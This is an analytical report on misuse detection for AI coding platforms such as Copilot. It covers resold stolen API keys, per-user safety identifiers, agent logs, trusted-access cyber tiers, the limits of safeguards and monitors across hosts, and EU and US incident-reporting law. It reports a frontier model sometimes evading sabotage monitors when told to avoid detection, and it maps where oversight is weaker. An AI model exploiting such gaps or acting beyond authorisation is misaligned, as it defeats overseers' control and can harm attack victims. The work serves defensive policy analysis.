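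Microsoft, as the cloud host, sued one group of resellers. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that in late July 2024 Microsoft discovered people using its customers' keys to generate illicit content. Microsoft found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a law firm's summary, adds that the group also used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

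Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published on 27 February, seven months after the discovery, names four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into those who built the tools, those who supplied them and those who used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft says the first lawsuit helped it learn more about the group, so usage logs were evidently not enough to identify everyone involved.

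After the seizure, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In one email that Microsoft published, the sender claimed that a single resale service had more than 3,500 users. The sender was anonymous and self-interested, but the figure suggests how many strangers may share a few stolen keys.

By 2026 this had become a larger business. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated several such thefts that year and published its findings on 2 November in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one case, in which someone who supplied keys to a resale service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 per second. The calls left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The service sold unlimited access for about $60 a month. Shivam's *Attackers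 are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a faster case from May 2026, which the security company CrowdStrike investigated. A thief sent nearly 200,000 requests through one compromised account in two minutes before rate limits took effect. CrowdStrike thought many of the requests came from the thief's own customers.

Google's researchers found that buyers on criminal forums mostly sought accounts for commercial models, such as Claude and Gemini, and coding tools, such as Cursor Pro and Devin, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese news report. Average prices for these accounts more than doubled in 2026.

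Theft on this scale is easy to notice because few companies multiply their usage overnight, and the victim will see the charges on the bill. Working out what any one buyer did is harder because the resale service mixes its customers' requests under the victim's key, much as a platform mixes its developers' requests under its own contract. Banning the account mostly harms the victim. The buyer may not lose access, because some sellers promise free replacement credentials if a provider blocks the first set, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting.

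### A worked example

A provider loses much of its ability to detect misuse when it cannot separate one user's requests from another's. Suppose a weak classifier flags 1% of an honest user's requests and 5% of a misuser's. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, because honest users are so much more numerous that they produce nearly all the flags.

If each user sends 200 requests, the honest user can expect 2 flags and the misuser 10. If a flag on one request does not change the chance of a flag on another, the honest user's count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.4. The misuser's expected count is 8 flags higher, a difference of 5.7 standard deviations, so a classifier that is nearly useless on one request is quite informative over 200.

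If the provider sees only the pooled traffic of 10,000 such users, it receives two million requests and expects about 20,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 141. The misuser's 8 extra flags amount to 0.06 of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice. About 53 of the 10,000 users would have to be misusers to raise the total by three standard deviations, and even then the provider would not know which ones.

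If the provider counts flags separately for each user, it can set an alarm at 10 flags. This catches the misuser 55% of the time and produces about 0.4 false alarms per 10,000 honest users. Lowering the alarm to 7 flags catches the misuser 88% of the time but produces about 43 false alarms per 10,000 honest users. With one misuser per 10,000 people, about 98% of the alarms at the lower setting would be false. Somebody has to review those alarms, usually by reading what the users wrote.

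Dividing the work between providers also weakens detection. If Copilot's automatic model selection sent half of the misuser's requests to OpenAI and half to Anthropic, each company would see only 5 flags on average. The 10-flag alarm would have about a 3% chance of going off at each company. GitHub would still see all 200 requests and, with a comparable classifier, could catch the misuser about half the time.

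The assumption of independence makes these numbers too optimistic. A coding agent repeats much of the conversation in each request, so one suspicious passage can cause a series of flags. Honest users also differ in how often they are flagged. A security tester might trigger the classifier as often as a criminal does, week after week, so counting flags would not distinguish them. The false alarms would therefore fall mostly on people who do legitimate security work, and a provider that suspended accounts based on the count alone would lose the customers who most need a model with these skills.

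### User identifiers

A provider can keep a count for each user without knowing the user's name. OpenAI's API has a field, `safety_identifier`, where a platform can put a code for the person behind each request. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI advises platforms to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which always turns the same input into the same string. The platform can send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. `safety_identifier` replaced an older field, `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*. Anthropic's API has a comparable field, `user_id`.

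OpenAI recommends the identifier for products in which individual people interact with a model, but does not require it. One reason it gives is that an identifier makes one user's misuse less likely to disrupt access for everyone else on the platform. OpenAI's *Safety checks* also mentions warnings and deactivation notices for individual identifiers, which a platform can forward to its own investigators. If GitHub sent identifiers, OpenAI could act against one developer using Copilot without limiting GitHub as a whole.

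Other intermediaries already support this. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that gives software developers access to models from several providers. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* explains how customers can attach a code to each request. Vercel asks them not to include any personal information.

GitHub does not say in its hosting documentation whether it sends such a code, and it might have reasons not to. A stable code would let the provider link everything one developer asks over months, and prompts often contain names or project details that reveal who the developer is. Hashing an email address may not hide it, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches, but a random code avoids this problem. Either kind of code would also show two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, how heavily each Copilot user relies on their models.

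Still, keeping the code alone reduces users' privacy fairly little if the provider stores no text. The alarm in the worked example requires only the code and a running total of flags, so a ZDR agreement that let the provider keep both would restore much of the lost detection. The provider could then tell GitHub that a particular user had reached 10 flags and ask it to investigate. Whether GitHub could do so effectively would depend on what it had kept.

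The code is also only as reliable as the platform's accounts. Someone with two Copilot accounts would probably have two codes. If a thief takes over a developer's account, the flags count against the developer. Platforms also create their codes separately, so OpenAI could not tell that a user GitHub had banned was now working through Cursor.

### Clio

Privacy concerns also apply to investigators who look for patterns. Anthropic analyses how people use Claude with a tool called Clio, which it describes as automated and privacy-preserving. In its August report, Anthropic credits Clio with discovering a Russian-speaking developer who was using Claude to write malware disguised as ordinary applications. The developer used Claude's website, its API and Claude Code. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating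 the code.

A tool like this can replace some of the reading that employees would otherwise do when they don't yet know what they are looking for. It also partly addresses the objection to monitoring, since a customer may mind an automated summary less than a stranger reading their source code. OpenAI and Anthropic developed automated monitoring further in the systems they announced for business customers later in 2026.

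But Clio needs conversations to analyse, and under ZDR there would be none left to go back to. It also could not have traced the VirusTotal samples to Claude by itself, because Anthropic presumably had to compare the files with code in its own records. And before Anthropic bans an account, someone should check that the user is not a professional malware researcher, which again means looking at that user's conversations. Anthropic's account of the case leaves out how many conversations its staff read after Clio flagged the developer, and how many other leads were wrong. Those two numbers would show how much privacy the tool preserves in practice.

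## 2025 and 2026: coding agents, and models with restricted cyber capabilities

Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 attacks because the attackers used its own product, Claude Code, under accounts that Anthropic controlled. GitHub introduced a coding agent for Copilot in May 2025 and a command-line tool that September. When a developer uses either one, GitHub or the developer's employer may know what the agent did and who asked for it, but the model provider may not. Knowing who asked became more important in 2026, when OpenAI began to reserve some cybersecurity help for people it had vetted.

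### How Copilot's agents run a command

A model only produces text, so to run a command in an agent, it writes a request to use a tool, such as a terminal. Suppose a developer assigns Copilot's coding agent a bug report about a login page that rejects names with apostrophes. GitHub starts a temporary virtual machine on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs, and copies the project onto it. GitHub then sends the model the bug report, some context and a list of available tools.

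The model might reply with a request to run the project's tests. GitHub's software runs them on the virtual machine and includes the output in the next prompt. If the output shows that three tests failed, the model might request a file, propose an edit and request another test run. This can continue for dozens of steps. The agent then puts its changes in a draft pull request, and a person decides whether to accept them.

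At launch, GitHub limited the agent's internet access to a list of trusted destinations, which customers could change. The agent could push code only to branches it had created. A person had to approve automated workflows before they ran on the agent's changes, and the developer who requested the work could not approve the pull request.

The command-line tool uses the same loop on the developer's computer. The developer must approve each command that could change something, unless they have already approved that type of command for the session or turned off approval requests. An approved command normally runs with the developer's own permissions, so it can reach the company's internal network or a live server whose password is on the laptop. The limits on GitHub's virtual machines do not apply.

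### What the provider can learn from the text

While an agent works, the provider's servers generate each proposed command and then receive its output, so the provider gets a fairly detailed account of the session and can usually infer whether a command ran. But the provider sees only the text that the agent's software returns. The software may shorten long output, and someone who builds their own agent can return invented results.

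Suppose an agent scans a machine at the address 10.0.0.12 and the output lists its open ports. Any private network can use that address, so thousands of companies probably have a machine there. The provider cannot tell whether the developer is testing their employer's server or one inside a hospital they have broken into. The employer could check its own network records to see whether the server is theirs.

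| Question | What the provider can infer | Who has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Which command did the model propose? | The exact text, while it processes the request | GitHub, in the coding agent's session log; the developer's machine, for the command-line tool |
| Did the command run? | Usually, from the output in the next prompt | The machine that ran it |
| What did it connect to? | Only the addresses that appear in the text | GitHub, for the coding agent; the employer's network, for the command-line tool |
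| Did a person approve it? | Only if the agent's software mentions it | The command-line tool, or the pull request |
| What happened to the code? | Nothing after the last request | The project's history on GitHub |

Developers can read the coding agent's session logs, so GitHub has to store them. GitHub therefore keeps more evidence of what the agent did than of a business customer's chat in an editor, where it deletes the prompts. It may be able to reconstruct an agent's session even after OpenAI has discarded its own copy under zero data retention (ZDR). GitHub's audit log for administrators records events such as policy changes but not the prompts that developers type on their own machines, so an employer that wants those prompts needs its own logging.

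Employers can also restrict agents in advance. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a single settings page for AI policies and a way to apply the same custom agents across a company. A list of permitted MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data, was still in preview. These controls do not give the model provider any more information.

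OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and GitHub lacks this record because OpenAI does not expose the raw text through its external interfaces. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that could read both a model's reasoning and its actions were much better at detecting sabotage than monitors that read only its reasoning. On Copilot, OpenAI has the reasoning and the proposed actions, but GitHub or the employer has the best evidence of what those actions did.

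### Claude and Codex inside GitHub

In February 2026, GitHub began offering Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as agents alongside its own. Developers with a suitable Copilot subscription can assign tasks to either one. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote much of the software for their agents, but GitHub runs the sessions and holds the accounts. Each provider can therefore probably see about as much as it can when Copilot's own agent uses its model, though it may find requests from its own software easier to interpret.

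Developers can also connect a separate ChatGPT or Claude account to a GitHub project. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI runs the environment and lets users choose which websites the agent may reach in each project. OpenAI then has access to the customer's account, the commands and the network settings. GitHub sees little more than the code and comments that arrive in the project.

Both arrangements can produce a pull request from "Codex". If the code is malicious, an investigator first has to find out whose account started the session, because that determines which company has the logs.

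### GPT-5.3-Codex and trusted access

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026).

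On the same day, OpenAI started a pilot scheme that linked cyber capabilities to the user's identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. Under the scheme, individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team, to face fewer obstacles in security work.

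For other users, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI initially applied some checks to whole accounts but planned to switch mostly to checks on individual requests.

Account-level checks work badly on third-party platforms. If OpenAI had treated GitHub as a single account, suspicious activity by a few developers could have switched every Copilot user to the weaker model. Checking each request separately avoids this but loses the evidence from an account's history. OpenAI showed the replacement model in its API logs and in Codex, but Copilot users would learn of the switch only if GitHub told them.

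GitHub (2026) added GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first "High" model, to Copilot on 9 February, including the coding agent and the command-line tool. Administrators of business plans had to enable it, a requirement GitHub (2026) repeated later that month when it brought the model to more products. In March, GitHub (2026) promised to keep the model available to business customers until 4 February 2027 to give them time for security reviews. By 17 May, just over three months after joining Copilot, it was the base model for those customers, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). Copilot uses the base model by default when an organisation has not yet approved any others.

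Meanwhile, OpenAI was adding more levels of access. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI warned that it might limit access to such models for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), particularly on third-party platforms, where it might know less about who was making a request, what systems they were working on and why. A blog post by Willison (2026) with the same title added that individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed.

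OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the access levels differed in practice. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular web programming tool. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but it would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to write software for attacking live targets, though OpenAI's published output reports a successful attack only on the test server.

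OpenAI says it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The main difference was which requests it would fulfill. The user's identity is therefore central to the safeguard, because whether the model should help depends on whether the user has permission to attack the target.

Anthropic and Google also put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's analyst report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. In addition, Anthropic uses classifiers that can block a harmful request in real time. These classifiers don't depend on the developer's identity, so they can work on platform traffic that Anthropic hosts, but they have the same difficulty distinguishing a security tester from a criminal.

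### Daybreak

OpenAI's trusted-access scheme is now part of a programme called Daybreak. In November 2026 it had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on a company's own systems and gives access to specialised cyber models, but it is normally open only to organisations.

An individual who applies for Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI's approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak for a ChatGPT workspace or an API project. In the Codex app, the user must then also switch it on for the request.

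In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue made a large difference:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Each percentage is the share of the work that the model completed. Blue still left many restrictions in place. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate, broader test of advanced cyber tasks.

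The Astra results did not reflect what most Blue users could get. In November, OpenAI's help page still listed Astra with standard safeguards for Blue customers. A later version of the page made an exception for Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Red itself had to be approved and switched on.

Customers may not resell Daybreak access, build it into a product or extend it to outside users. OpenAI already had a similar rule in June, before it introduced Astra. Under the contract, if someone uses a customer's approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover the liabilities, without the usual limit on how much it can owe. A platform with millions of users would have trouble accepting that risk. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for companies that want to offer such capabilities to their own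 customers.

Vetted access can work on another company's cloud. For Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, OpenAI lists separate model names for Blue and Red users and applies a special version of its services agreement to customers with trusted access. Each customer has its own approval and contract, so OpenAI knows whom it vetted even though the requests go through Amazon. A Copilot subscription doesn't include that approval or contract.

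### A vetted researcher who uses Copilot

Suppose a security researcher with Daybreak Blue wants to check that a patch works, so she asks GPT-5.6 Sol to write an exploit for the flaw the patch is meant to fix. If she signs in to Codex with her approved account and has Daybreak enabled, OpenAI can connect the request to her approval, and the model will probably help.

She then opens Copilot, chooses GPT-5.6 Sol and asks the same question. GitHub can identify her GitHub account, but it sends the request under its own contract with OpenAI, and her approval is tied to her OpenAI account. OpenAI's instructions for using Daybreak cover Codex, ChatGPT, its Responses API and Bedrock, but do not mention Copilot. The ban on using Daybreak in customer-facing products also appears to exclude Copilot. She will almost certainly get the standard safeguards, under which the same model completed only 5% of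 such work in OpenAI's tests.

The refusal might even advise her to apply for trusted access, as OpenAI's standard message did in the React example. If she tries again and GitHub sends OpenAI a code for each developer, several blocked requests might lead OpenAI to treat her code as high-risk and apply stricter refusals. OpenAI would then suspect her of being an attacker, with no easy way to discover that it had already vetted her as a defender under another identity.

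If she wanted to use Astra, she might lose nothing by switching to Copilot. Blue alone does not reduce Astra's refusals, so she would get standard safeguards in Codex too. A researcher at a company with Red approval would lose much more.

Bringing her own key might solve the problem: her employer could create an access key in an API project with Daybreak enabled and enter it in Copilot. For older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the Responses API uses the highest available Daybreak tier if the request does not specify one, so the approval could carry over without special support from GitHub. Beginning with GPT-6.1 Terra, software has to request reduced refusals explicitly, so the approval would carry over only if Copilot lets her make that request. GitHub's built-in models would still handle some of an agent's steps under the standard safeguards. Her employer would also need to confirm that OpenAI's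 approval covers this use.

OpenAI is cautious about people it cannot identify. A Copilot subscription doesn't give anyone Daybreak's reduced refusals, including criminals. This mostly burdens legitimate researchers, who must either accept refusals or use a second tool.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Copilot

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on protected targets when given only a general goal.

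In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked for 29 hours to build an exploit for a widely used browser. Experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so its results support the Critical rating less strongly than OpenAI's results do.

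OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to a limited group of organisations in Daybreak. Other customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Microsoft opened a limited access programme on Azure the same day. On 4 September, GitHub announced that the model was generally available in Copilot for its Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans, with a gradual rollout. Amazon made it generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

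Copilot subscribers whom OpenAI had never vetted could start to receive Astra one day after the first Daybreak organisations did. It came with standard safeguards, and OpenAI still restricted advanced cyber work to approved users. However, Astra was immediately available in Copilot's coding agent and command-line tool, where a model can work through many steps on its own.

GitHub enables new models automatically for business customers unless an administrator has switched off that default or disabled the model. This applied to Astra, so a company that had never changed the setting could have given its developers the model without deciding to. The default does not seem to depend on how dangerous the provider considers a model. Administrators had to opt in to GPT-5.3-Codex, even though it had a lower cyber rating than Astra. Businesses also have to opt in to Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic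 retains data.

There is some justification for this, because Astra was also harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol, so an administrator might reasonably prefer it. But GitHub's announcement discusses coding performance and price and does not mention the Critical rating, so administrators had to learn about it elsewhere.

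GitHub lists Astra among the models covered by its zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI offers ZDR for Astra to approved API customers on supported interfaces. Astra has OpenAI's highest cyber rating, but that rating alone did not make data retention mandatory in Copilot.

### Which safeguards travel with Astra

| Safeguard | How it works | On Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model has learned to decline harmful requests | Present wherever Astra runs |
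| Activation classifiers | They look for warning signs inside the model and can pause an answer for a second check | Only if the host runs them |
| Misuse monitor | A fast classifier flags cyber or biological topics, and a second model blocks high-risk answers | Only if the host or OpenAI runs it |
| Misalignment monitor | It checks the model's reasoning and actions for things the user did not authorise | Depends on how GitHub connects to the model |
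| Stricter refusals for risky accounts | OpenAI tightens the limits after suspicious use | Needs a code for each developer |
| Daybreak | OpenAI relaxes the limits for vetted users | Apparently unavailable through GitHub's contract |

Astra runs for Copilot on both OpenAI's servers and GitHub's Azure infrastructure. Its trained refusals work the same way on both because they are part of the model, but the classifiers and monitors are separate software. Microsoft's announcement of Astra on Azure lists content filtering, safety evaluations and monitoring among the available tools, and says customers remain responsible for choosing and configuring suitable controls. It does not mention OpenAI's activation classifiers or misalignment monitor, though OpenAI may require Microsoft to run equivalents under a confidential contract.

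The newest of these safeguards, the misalignment monitor, addresses the risk that an agent will do something harmful without being asked, such as deleting data or breaking into a system to finish a task. OpenAI says it covers Astra in Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API. It does not cover the older Chat Completions API, because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. Copilot's agents need to do both, so GitHub probably uses the Responses API or something similar.

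Even then, the monitor's capabilities depend on the type of connection. If the software keeps a persistent link or chain of thought between steps, OpenAI can follow the session and stop it. If each request is independent, OpenAI still checks it and can send an alert, but cannot link the requests into a complete session or pause it automatically. Independent requests often include the earlier steps as text, so the monitor may have enough context to detect a problem but be unable to stop it. OpenAI does not say which type of connection Copilot uses.

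When a task is stopped in Codex, the developer may be able to read an explanation, review what the agent did and let it continue. On the API, the task ends, and OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) commitments sometimes prevent it from giving a detailed explanation. A Copilot user might see only that the agent failed partway through.

Alerts raise a similar problem. OpenAI lets business customers receive automatic notices about possible misalignment, which they can send to their security teams. On Copilot, OpenAI's customer is GitHub, so if a bank's developer starts an agent that begins copying private data, the bank would need GitHub to pass on the warning.

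The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not check each action in advance, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Controls on the platform can act earlier. GitHub's network limits can block a connection, and the command-line tool can ask the developer before running a risky command. These controls do not depend on the model's chain of thought, which is useful because Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks and avoid detection, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors.

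### Comparing direct and platform access

OpenAI evaluated Astra's misuse monitor offline on difficult examples, including some material from real use. Four outside companies also tried to defeat the safeguards through a special testing API that showed which layer had blocked a request, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. These results are encouraging for OpenAI's own safeguards, but the tests OpenAI describes do not establish whether those safeguards work equally well through Copilot, once GitHub adds its filters, removes or changes information, or sends a request to Azure.

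OpenAI's documentation confirms that the misalignment monitor can do less on some connections than on others. For a fair comparison, testers could send the same prompts and agent tasks to Astra through OpenAI's API and through Copilot, then count the refusals and blocked answers and measure how far an agent got before something stopped it. They would need GitHub's help to do this properly, since a Copilot user cannot choose whether OpenAI or Azure handles a request.

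## August 2025 to 2026: what the law asks of model developers and platforms

Until August 2025, contracts and company policy largely decided who oversaw a model on a coding platform. That month, the European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on providers of general-purpose models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All three laws place most of the duties on the company that trains the model, even if another company sells access to it and keeps the records.

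### The AI Act's duties for model providers

The AI Act treats a model separately from a product built on it. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it can do many different tasks, and OpenAI is its provider. Copilot is an AI system that contains such models, and GitHub is a *downstream provider*, a company that integrates a model into its own system.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, mainly requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. OpenAI can do all of this without seeing any Copilot prompts, because the information concerns the model and how OpenAI made it.

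The EU AI Act's Annex XII sets the minimum information that GitHub must receive, including a general description of the model, its usage policy and the technical means of integrating it. The documentation must be good enough for GitHub to understand what the model can and cannot do. Article 53 does not require GitHub to tell OpenAI how Copilot's users behave.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless the models pose systemic risk. If Kimi K2.7 Code qualifies for the exemption, GitHub has no right under Article 53 to demand documentation from Moonshot and must rely on what Moonshot chose to publish.

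*Systemic risk* is risk that comes from the most advanced AI capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the frontier models of OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly exceed. Under *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

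A provider can evaluate a model in its own laboratory. Securing the model is harder when it runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers, but the provider can write security requirements into the hosting contract and check that the host meets them. Neither task requires access to customers' prompts. Reducing risks and reporting incidents depend much more on what people do with the model, so the provider may need the platform's help with both.

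Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No public decision appears to have tested these powers on traffic through a platform yet.

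### When a platform becomes a provider

GitHub would take on a model provider's duties if it changed a model enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers companies to the July 2025 guidelines on who counts as a provider. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

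Very little of what Copilot does comes near this limit. Its filters, instructions and automatic model selection do not change the model's weights and use no training compute. Fine-tuning a model on one company's code changes the weights, but normally takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

A platform can still make a model much more dangerous without reaching the threshold, for example by giving it a terminal, removing the step where a person approves commands, and connecting it to a live server. Computing power is easy to count but a poor measure of such changes.

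### Monitoring after release

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the detail behind Article 55. Independent experts prepared it, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. Providers that do not follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

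The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to "appropriate post-market monitoring" from a model's release until its retirement, to find out whether the model's risks have become unacceptable. It gives eleven examples of suitable methods. One is to log and analyse prompts, responses and metadata in ways that preserve privacy. Several others require no access to traffic, such as collecting users' feedback, offering rewards for reported flaws, and searching known malware and public forums for signs of misuse.

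A provider that cannot see Copilot's prompts could therefore argue that it monitors in other ways. These would be weaker than seeing the prompts, since it is seldom possible to tell from a malware sample which model wrote it.

The Code is stricter about a signatory's own products. A signatory that provides a system containing its own model must monitor the model within that system. OpenAI therefore has to monitor Astra in Codex, but this rule does not cover Astra in Copilot, because GitHub provides Copilot. The rule would cover Microsoft's MAI-Code in Copilot if that model posed systemic risk. Copilot could then offer both models under different monitoring rules, with the stricter ones applying to MAI-Code.

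OpenAI still has to consider Copilot before it releases a model. Its safety measures must withstand deliberate attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". It must also describe to the AI Office its assumptions about how other companies will integrate the model. If OpenAI relies on its misuse monitor to keep Astra's cyber risk acceptable, it should be able to explain what keeps that risk acceptable when Astra runs on Azure.

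A provider can probably meet the monitoring duty without storing Copilot's prompts if it has other evidence, such as classifier results or regular reports from GitHub. It would have trouble defending having no evidence from a product with 50 million users.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under the Code, a provider must send an initial report to the AI Office within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
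- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI reads in a newspaper that hackers have attacked a power station, the two days don't start until it has some reason to connect the attack with its model. A provider that stores nothing and hears nothing from the platform may never have such a reason.

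The initial report covers the basic facts, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It must also analyze the causes, including the responses that led to the incident and the prompts behind them, which the provider may not have under zero data retention (ZDR). The Code requires information only to the best of the provider's knowledge and allows the provider to note what is missing, so OpenAI could comply fully and still be unable to tell the AI Office what the model did.

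Samwald and colleagues warn that information about an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company hears of it. The law firm act legal, in its guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, treats this as a reason for providers to track relevant information continuously. But the Code does not expressly require them to store prompts. They must keep incident documentation for at least five years, which helps only if they collected the evidence in the first place.

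Providers must also tell platforms and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents. GitHub can use such a channel for an incident involving Astra, but the Code does not oblige it to. By signing the Code, Microsoft committed to reporting incidents involving its own models.

Chapter IX of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to monitor them and report serious incidents. A general coding assistant is normally outside that category, so GitHub usually has no duty under the Act to report an incident on Copilot, even though it is often the company best placed to recognise one.

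### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The law covers third-party distribution because it defines "deploy" to include making a model available to another company to use or combine with other software. OpenAI therefore deploys Astra when it supplies the model to GitHub, and must publish a transparency report on Astra no later than that. Reselling access does not make GitHub a frontier developer. Microsoft could be one if it trained a large enough model, but it would have to report only on its own models.

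A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not define "discovery" or require developers to search platform traffic for incidents.

The law can still require monitoring indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to incidents, and they must follow it. If OpenAI promised in its framework to monitor Astra on every platform and didn't, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It would face a lower risk of a penalty if its framework made no promises about platforms.

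Few incidents on a coding platform would meet the definition anyway. Most of it concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if the model also acted without meaningful human oversight. The GTG-1002 campaign that used Claude Code in 2025 would probably not have qualified, because people chose its targets and approved the main steps.

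An incident can also count without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This wording is awkward for platforms that have their own controls. An incident might count if an agent on Copilot tricked OpenAI's misalignment monitor, but might not if the agent evaded GitHub's network limits, because those controls belong to GitHub.

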